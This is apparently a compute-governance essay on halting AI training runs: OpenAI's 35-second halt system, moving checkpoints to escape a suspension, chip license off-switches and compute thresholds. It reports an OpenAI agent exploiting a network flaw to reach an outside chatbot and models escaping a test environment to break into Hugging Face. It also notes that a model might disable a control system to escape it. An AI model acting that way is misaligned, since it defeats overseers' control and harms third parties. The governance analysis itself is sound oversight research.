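The most specific published figure for speed comes from an AI developer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, explains how the company contains its models during research. Its measures include a central system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause. The system covers all research jobs that involve inference, including the attempts that models generate during reinforcement learning.

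OpenAI can halt AI models in development within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The halt takes place in the shared system that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. The delay occurs because jobs need permission to run inference, and the system stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking each one afresh. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

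Stopping a model's output would soon interrupt reinforcement learning, because the training program would run out of new attempts to score. It would not by itself stop runs that train on stored text, because they generate no output. OpenAI presumably has other ways to stop those runs.

A cloud provider couldn't simply copy the system, because OpenAI controls the software that runs its models, while a provider usually doesn't control its customers' software. The provider would have to stop the machines instead, which might be about as fast.

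Deciding to stop a training run can take much longer than stopping it. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a training task exploited a network flaw to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that the job wasn't stopped for another two and a half hours.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month earlier, sets a stricter rule. When software detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A provider could adopt the same default for its largest clusters, but its staff would know much less about what the customer was doing.

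### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft's withdrawal of services from an Israeli military unit shows how one cloud provider handled a suspension. On August 6, 2025, *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using Azure to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. On August 15, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by an outside law firm and noted that its standard terms prohibit such use. On September 25, it disabled some of the unit's cloud and AI services (Dawn, *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review*, 2025).

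Microsoft's president, Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had examined its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and messages. It did not open the customer's files. The records included information about the Israeli defense ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, and supported parts of the newspaper's account. Smith also acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

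The provider's records were therefore good enough to support an accusation, but they probably would not have led anyone to make one. The same could easily happen with a training run, where an employee's tip might direct a provider to records that had seemed unremarkable.

Microsoft suspended the services 50 days after the first report. The unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of that report, according to *Guardian* reporting quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer the data to AWS, so the surveillance may have continued on another company's machines.

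### Resuming from a checkpoint

A developer who expects a suspension could move a partly trained model in the same way. To resume a run exactly, the training program needs the weights and some additional numbers, mainly running averages of past gradients. A common setup stores 14 bytes per weight, so for a model with a trillion weights

checkpoint size ≈ 14 × 10^12 bytes = 14 terabytes

Over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, a customer could copy this in about 19 minutes.

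Suppose a provider halts a 90-day run on day 60. If the program saves a checkpoint every hour, the developer loses at most an hour of work. With the last checkpoint and a similar cluster elsewhere, the developer could finish in another 30 days.

A lasting suspension has to cover stored data as well as chips. The provider would block outgoing transfers before telling the customer, then stop the job and freeze the customer's storage. It can freeze encrypted files even if it can't read them. Deleting the files would be worse because it would destroy evidence and make a mistaken suspension impossible to undo.

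Freezing helps only if the provider holds the only copy of the checkpoints. A cautious developer may keep a backup with another company anyway. Sending one 14-terabyte checkpoint a day uses an average of 1.3 gigabits per second, which wouldn't look unusual for a customer with 20,000 chips.

The provider would have to restrict outgoing data from the start of the run to prevent the model from being copied elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights inside a data center, although they propose it for monitoring finished models. If outgoing traffic were limited to 100 megabits per second, copying the full checkpoint would take about 13 days, while copying the weights alone, at two bytes each, would take less than two. This limit would be more than enough for text answers but would inconvenience customers who move large data sets between providers, so few would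 accept it voluntarily.

Other providers would also need to know about the suspension, or the developer could place a new order with one of them. This requires the same shared customer codes as detecting a split run, and the developer could evade it in the same way, by ordering through a shell company.

### Runs spread over several sites

If three providers each host a third of a run that uses low-communication training and one of them halts its chips, the other two groups can continue. The developer loses the halted group's work since the last exchange of updates, and the rest of the run takes about one and a half times as long unless the developer rents replacement chips. Software based on Google's Decoupled DiLoCo could handle the halted group the same way it handles a chip failure.

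Providers that share a training run would have to halt it at the same time. If one halted its part a day before the others, the developer would have a day to copy the latest checkpoint.

When a single company coordinates the sites, a government can order that company to stop. Kryś and colleagues are more worried about decentralised runs, in which many people contribute chips. In a fully peer-to-peer network, the machines coordinate directly with one another. If one drops out, the rest reorganise and continue, and a replacement can get instructions from the other machines.

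As of 2025, no training project was fully decentralized. Most still relied on a central server to combine updates or an organization to assign work, and either would be an obvious target for a halt order. The developers recognized that these networks might have no off-switch but had no clear solution.

### The price of a mistake

At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, wrongly suspending a customer with 20,000 chips wastes

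20,000 × 24 × $2.50 = $1.2 million a day

Rental prices vary with the chip and the length of the contract, and each 50-cent difference changes the result by $240,000 a day. The figure also leaves out idle staff and the cost of releasing a model late. The loss could be much larger for a company that sells access to a chatbot, because its users would lose service immediately.

The length of a suspension matters more than the exact price. A 30-minute pause would cost $25,000, which is small compared with the cost of the run. A 41-day suspension, as long as Microsoft took from announcing its review to reaching a decision, would cost about $49 million. Briefly pausing a suspicious run seems reasonable, but only if someone can investigate quickly.

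Automatic suspension would be hard to justify with current detectors. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the windows from other work, and nobody knows how often it would wrongly flag a large inference service. A person should at least check the flag against the customer's order and stated purpose before halting a run.

Heim and colleagues want a process for appeal and corrective action, but they don't describe one in detail. The customer would need a decision within days, from someone other than the official or provider that ordered the halt. The customer could show its training records to an independent reviewer under a confidentiality agreement. The provider would also have to keep the chips reserved during the appeal, because a customer who won might otherwise find no free cluster of the same size.

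Halting a training run leaves chips idle, and someone has to pay for them. Making the government pay when it orders a mistaken halt would discourage careless orders. Providers would probably want legal protection when they act in good faith, like the protection US banks have when they report suspicious transactions.

OpenAI's experience suggests that restarting paused jobs can be slow. In July 2026, its models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused inference on its most advanced models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each job individually before letting it resume, and a significant number were still paused in mid-August. The company said the stronger security had come at "great cost" and delayed its research.

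That safety problem affected many jobs. A provider that suspended one customer's run by mistake should be able to restart it faster. The provider would still have to check the servers for faults, restore access to storage and the network, and let the customer confirm that the checkpoint was intact. If the suspension was justified but the customer had since fixed the violation, the provider could restart the run with conditions, such as a limit on further computing.

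### Misuse of a halt system

Anyone who gained control of a provider's halt system could use it to sabotage or blackmail the provider's customers. Stopping 500,000 chips for a day would waste $30 million of computing at $2.50 per chip-hour. A corrupt official could target a single company, perhaps to help a competitor.

Providers can limit the damage by requiring two people to approve each halt, checking that government orders carry a valid digital signature, and allowing each order to affect only one customer. They should also keep a record of halts on a separate system, so that an attacker can't erase it. These precautions slow the response, but getting two approvals should take minutes, while finding out what a customer is doing may take hours or days.

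It is less clear what should happen when the halt system breaks. OpenAI designed its system to stop model output if Control Room goes down, so that a model or an intruder can't escape control by disabling it, but this means an outage also stops legitimate work. That may be tolerable for one company's research, but a cloud provider also serves hospitals and banks. The provider could keep customers' work running during an outage and reserve the stricter design for very large training clusters, if their owners agreed or the law required it.

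### Chips that need a license to run

Ansari rates access control by cloud providers as "currently deployable", but notes that it doesn't reach developers that own their chips and that customers can move to countries with looser rules. Some researchers have therefore proposed chips that stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their license.

The most detailed design uses the thousands of small security blocks that Ansari also considered for metering. Each block controls a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. To renew its usage allowance, a block generates a random number, and the regulator returns a license signed with a secret key. The block checks the signature using a matching public key built into the chip. The number is different each time, so the owner can't reuse an old license. When the allowance runs out, the block disables its circuitry and the chip produces errors.

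A milder design slows the chip to 1 percent of its normal speed when the license expires. A training run that should take 90 days would then take almost 25 years. Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by buying a license, so part of the idea has a commercial precedent. A third proposal would disable a chip that can't prove it is in a permitted location.

Licenses are a slow way to stop a run unless they expire often. With a 30-day license, a chip could keep training for up to 30 days after the regulator refused to renew it. Daily licenses would stop a run sooner, but if each chip had 10,000 blocks that each needed their own signature, ten million chips would need about 1.2 million signatures a second. If the licensing service failed for more than a day, all ten million chips could stop.

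Ansari rates these off-switches as requiring research and development, because nobody has a working prototype. As with on-chip meters, the new chips would take years to replace older ones, which would keep working without a license. An owner might try to remove or bypass the security blocks. The tamper-proof enclosure proposed for metering could also permanently disable the chip if someone breaks in.

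NVIDIA opposes off-switches. In an August 2025 blog post, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that they would be permanent flaws that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He compared them to the Clipper chip, an encryption device the US government promoted in the 1990s that let officials listen in. Researchers soon found weaknesses in it. Reber also rejected the comparison with remotely wiping a lost phone, because that is an optional feature the owner controls.

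The company has a commercial interest here, because customers abroad may avoid chips that the US government can switch off. Days before the post, Chinese regulators had summoned it over suspected backdoors in chips it sold in China. But its security objection is serious. Data center owners can already turn servers off remotely, but a stolen password for one data center wouldn't stop every chip of that model worldwide. A stolen licensing key could let a thief issue licenses to anyone, and a regulator couldn't easily replace the matching public key if the manufacturer had built it permanently into the chips.

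Governments could share the authority, so that no country could stop another's chips alone. Proposals for this require all or most of a group of governments to approve before a large run can start or a license can be renewed. Ansari rates shared control of training runs as speculative. It has no prototype, and nobody has settled what happens when one government doesn't answer. If silence counts as refusal and approval must be unanimous, a single government could stop everyone's chips by not answering. If silence counts as consent, a government that wants to stop a run has to object before the deadline.

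## Does the size of a run still show which models matter?

Most of the proposals ask a provider to look for training runs above some number of FLOP, often 10^26. Finding every such run would accomplish little if important models came from smaller ones. By December 2026, the assumption that they won't looks much weaker, though governments had good reasons for it.

### The case for thresholds

A developer has to decide the size of a run before it starts in order to reserve enough chips. Erben and colleagues think developers usually know one to three weeks before the main training begins that a model will pass a compute threshold, whereas the model's capabilities can't be tested until it exists. A provider can also estimate a run's size without seeing any code or data. Because very large runs are expensive, a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small companies.

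The size of a run also used to predict a model's ability well. Language models start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Their remaining prediction error, called the loss, falls fairly steadily as developers use more computing. Erben and colleagues show this pattern in 231 language models. More computing also tends to improve average results across many tests, though it predicts any single skill poorly.

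### Leading models below 10^26

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. These totals include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post that cites another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish. Kaplan also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run passing 10^26 FLOP, even if it didn't limit the pace of its own research, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

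Kaplan's statement was only about most models. In a reply to the forum post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26. If so, a provider watching for runs of that size would have found Anthropic's strongest models but missed others that also advanced the frontier. Other developers may use more compute per model, so the share of such models that providers would miss across the industry is unknown.

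### Sixfold gains in efficiency

Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure this effect. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 standard tests into one capability scale, and assumed that

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

where k is how much extra computing helps and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. From three generations of Meta's Llama models, they estimated k at 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

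e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

After two years, reaching the same capability takes 1/36 of the computing. A model that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 2.8 × 10^24. The developer would need about 1,060 H100s for 90 days instead of 38,000, and at $2 per chip-hour the cost would fall from $164 million to less than $5 million, which many companies could afford. Over the same two years, models trained with 10^26 FLOP would have improved by about 0.6 on the capability scale, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

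The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to 50-fold a year, and at 50-fold, two years would reduce the 38,000 chips to 15. The Llama 3.1 models alone imply about 20-fold, while the two older generations imply four- or fivefold, and Ho and colleagues don't know why the estimates differ. They also assumed that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large runs, which they didn't have the data to check.

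Earlier gains in algorithmic efficiency were slower. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reported a 44-fold gain for image recognition over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Even at that rate, a fixed compute threshold would cover a different set of capabilities within a few years.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers have also moved computing out of pretraining. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a combined capability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss but scored only 137. Most of the difference probably comes from reinforcement learning. The research group Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best scores on its own index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time developers turned to models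 trained this way.

A threshold based only on pretraining would therefore have ranked these models in the wrong order. Counting reinforcement learning as well is fairer, but hard for a provider because much of the work looks like inference.

Erben and colleagues give an extreme example, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It searched through many possible continuations to choose each move, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while learning from the move took only about 10^11. A provider that counted only the computing it recognized as training would have recorded less than 0.2% of the total.

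The imbalance is smaller for a language model trained on everything it generates. Generating a token takes about a third as many FLOP as training on it, so generation accounts for a quarter of the total. But chips are usually less efficient at generation. If they reach only a fifth of their training utilization, generation takes up more than 60 percent of the chip time. A provider that assumed training-level utilization throughout would then report twice the true FLOP total. One that counted only the hours its classifier labeled as training would report three-quarters of the true total. Generation's share would be larger still if developers discarded most of the model's attempts.

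The developer can also run the writing and the learning on separate clusters, possibly with separate providers. The provider that hosts the writing would see what looks like a large inference service. It might notice that the service has few outside users and that new weights keep arriving, but the published classifiers don't use either signal.

### Distillation and computing at inference

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model can become much more capable than one would expect from the size of its own training run. Erben and colleagues cite a related experiment in which extra training on high-quality synthetic data raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion weights on a school mathematics test from 45 to 68 percent. The extra training took only about 2 percent as much computing as the original training.

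Suppose a teacher model with a trillion weights is used to train a model with 50 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. Training the small model takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and running the teacher on the same tokens takes another 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count the teacher's computing if it supplies probabilities for each token, but not if it generates reusable training text. So the same amount of computing could put the small model above or below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

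If the developer buys the teacher's answers from another company, the provider sees only the small run and some incoming text, and may not know that there is a teacher. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate because the final training run alone can understate the computing behind them. A distilled model doesn't usually surpass its teacher by much, so distillation is more of a problem for rules meant to limit the spread of a capability than for rules meant to find the most advanced model.

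Developers can also improve results after training by letting a model work for longer on each task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found in *More compute, more capability* that raising the limit on computing during a test changes a model's measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A training threshold does not count this computing. It does appear in a provider's billing records, but a provider that uses a classifier to exclude inference would ignore it.

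### Lower or revised thresholds

Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, 机器之心 reports. In 2025, by contrast, Erben and colleagues recommended that the EU raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the lower figure would cover too many older models that probably posed no systemic risk, and regulators could not examine them all.

The burden on a provider also depends on the threshold. The table assumes a provider with 500,000 H100s, all rented throughout the year and running at 34 percent utilization. It shows the maximum number of customers that could reach each threshold in that year, and how many of them a classifier would wrongly flag. The second figure assumes that 60 percent of those customers are doing something other than training and that the classifier makes errors at the rate Rahman and Tajdari measured.

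| Threshold | Rental cost at $2 per chip-hour | Most customers above it | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | $164 million | 53 | 1 |
| 10^25 FLOP | $16 million | 534 | 10 |
| 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | $4.6 million | About 1,900 | 35 |

The real numbers would be lower, because some customers rent far more than the threshold and many rent far less. False alarms could still make up a larger share of flags at lower thresholds if smaller customers are less likely to be training models.

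Even at $4,500 per customer review, 1,900 reviews would cost about $8.6 million, or 0.1 percent of the $8.8 billion that such a provider would earn in a year. Finding enough people who could tell whether a customer's explanation made sense would be harder than paying for the reviews, and the regulator would need such people too.

Lowering the threshold once would not be enough. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the threshold would have to fall by a factor of about 2.4 every six months, which is how often Erben and colleagues would review it. After four years, a run that once needed 38,000 H100s would need 29, or about four servers. No provider could investigate every customer of that size, so lowering the threshold can delay the spread of a capability to unmonitored customers but not prevent it.

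Erben and colleagues would rather use thresholds to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They suggest setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known run. It would rise as runs grew, so the number of customers to examine and the number of false alarms would stay roughly constant. But someone would have to know the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret. The threshold would also miss a developer that reached the frontier with a tenth as much computing as its largest competitor.

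A regulator therefore has to decide whether to track a dangerous capability or the latest models. Erben and colleagues note that if society learns to defend itself against a capability, the regulator may have less reason to keep tracking it as smaller runs become able to produce it.

### Looking at developers instead of runs

Even with smaller training runs, Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company can therefore keep every run below 10^26 FLOP and still use far more than that in a year. A rule based on the company's total use would cover such a company without anyone having to decide which FLOP belonged to which model.

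This would be the easiest rule for a provider to apply, because it could use its billing records. If the trigger were 10^27 FLOP a year, the provider in the table could have at most five customers above it. Some would be false alarms, such as a company that runs a popular chatbot on someone else's model, but the provider could probably identify them by asking a few questions. It would not need a classifier, but it would still need to know about shell companies and what compute its customers rent from other providers.

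The regulator would then have to find out how the developer uses its computing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate their computing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have each company log every job, with its chip-hours and purpose. They think basic logs would be too easy to manipulate, but stricter audits could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to mislead the auditors. Cloud providers could help by confirming that the chip-hours in a developer's log match its invoices.

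The log's usefulness depends on its categories. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capability research than leave real capability research uncounted. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but the company would then get no credit for spending its computing on safety or on serving customers.

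A company-wide trigger misses small developers that use others' discoveries to train a dangerous model cheaply. California's government may avoid this gap by applying the most basic duties regardless of size. In November 2026 it recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Those duties would fall on developers, and a compute provider could hardly check which of its thousands of customers had met them.

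### Size as a first filter

Size can still be useful if passing a threshold only triggers a closer look. The EU's AI Act works partly this way, since its threshold creates only a presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a smaller model after assessing it. A provider under such a system would examine as many customers as under any other threshold, but an honest customer flagged by mistake would usually face some paperwork instead of a halted run.

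The closer look has to measure what the model can do, and a provider can't measure most of that. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning and that developers could make it look worse with almost no harm to their business, since customers don't pay for low loss. Poor results on a broad set of tests are harder to fake without making the product worse. Kaplan would use loss as an early warning alongside such tests, and would let independent evaluators examine models inside the company before release.

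Test results could also expose errors in the compute figures. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. The developer may have understated its compute, used a larger model as a teacher or found a better algorithm. A provider's records could help rule out the first explanation, but checking the other two would require the developer's own records. This check would also reach some models that never crossed a threshold, but only after training, when it would be too late to stop the run.
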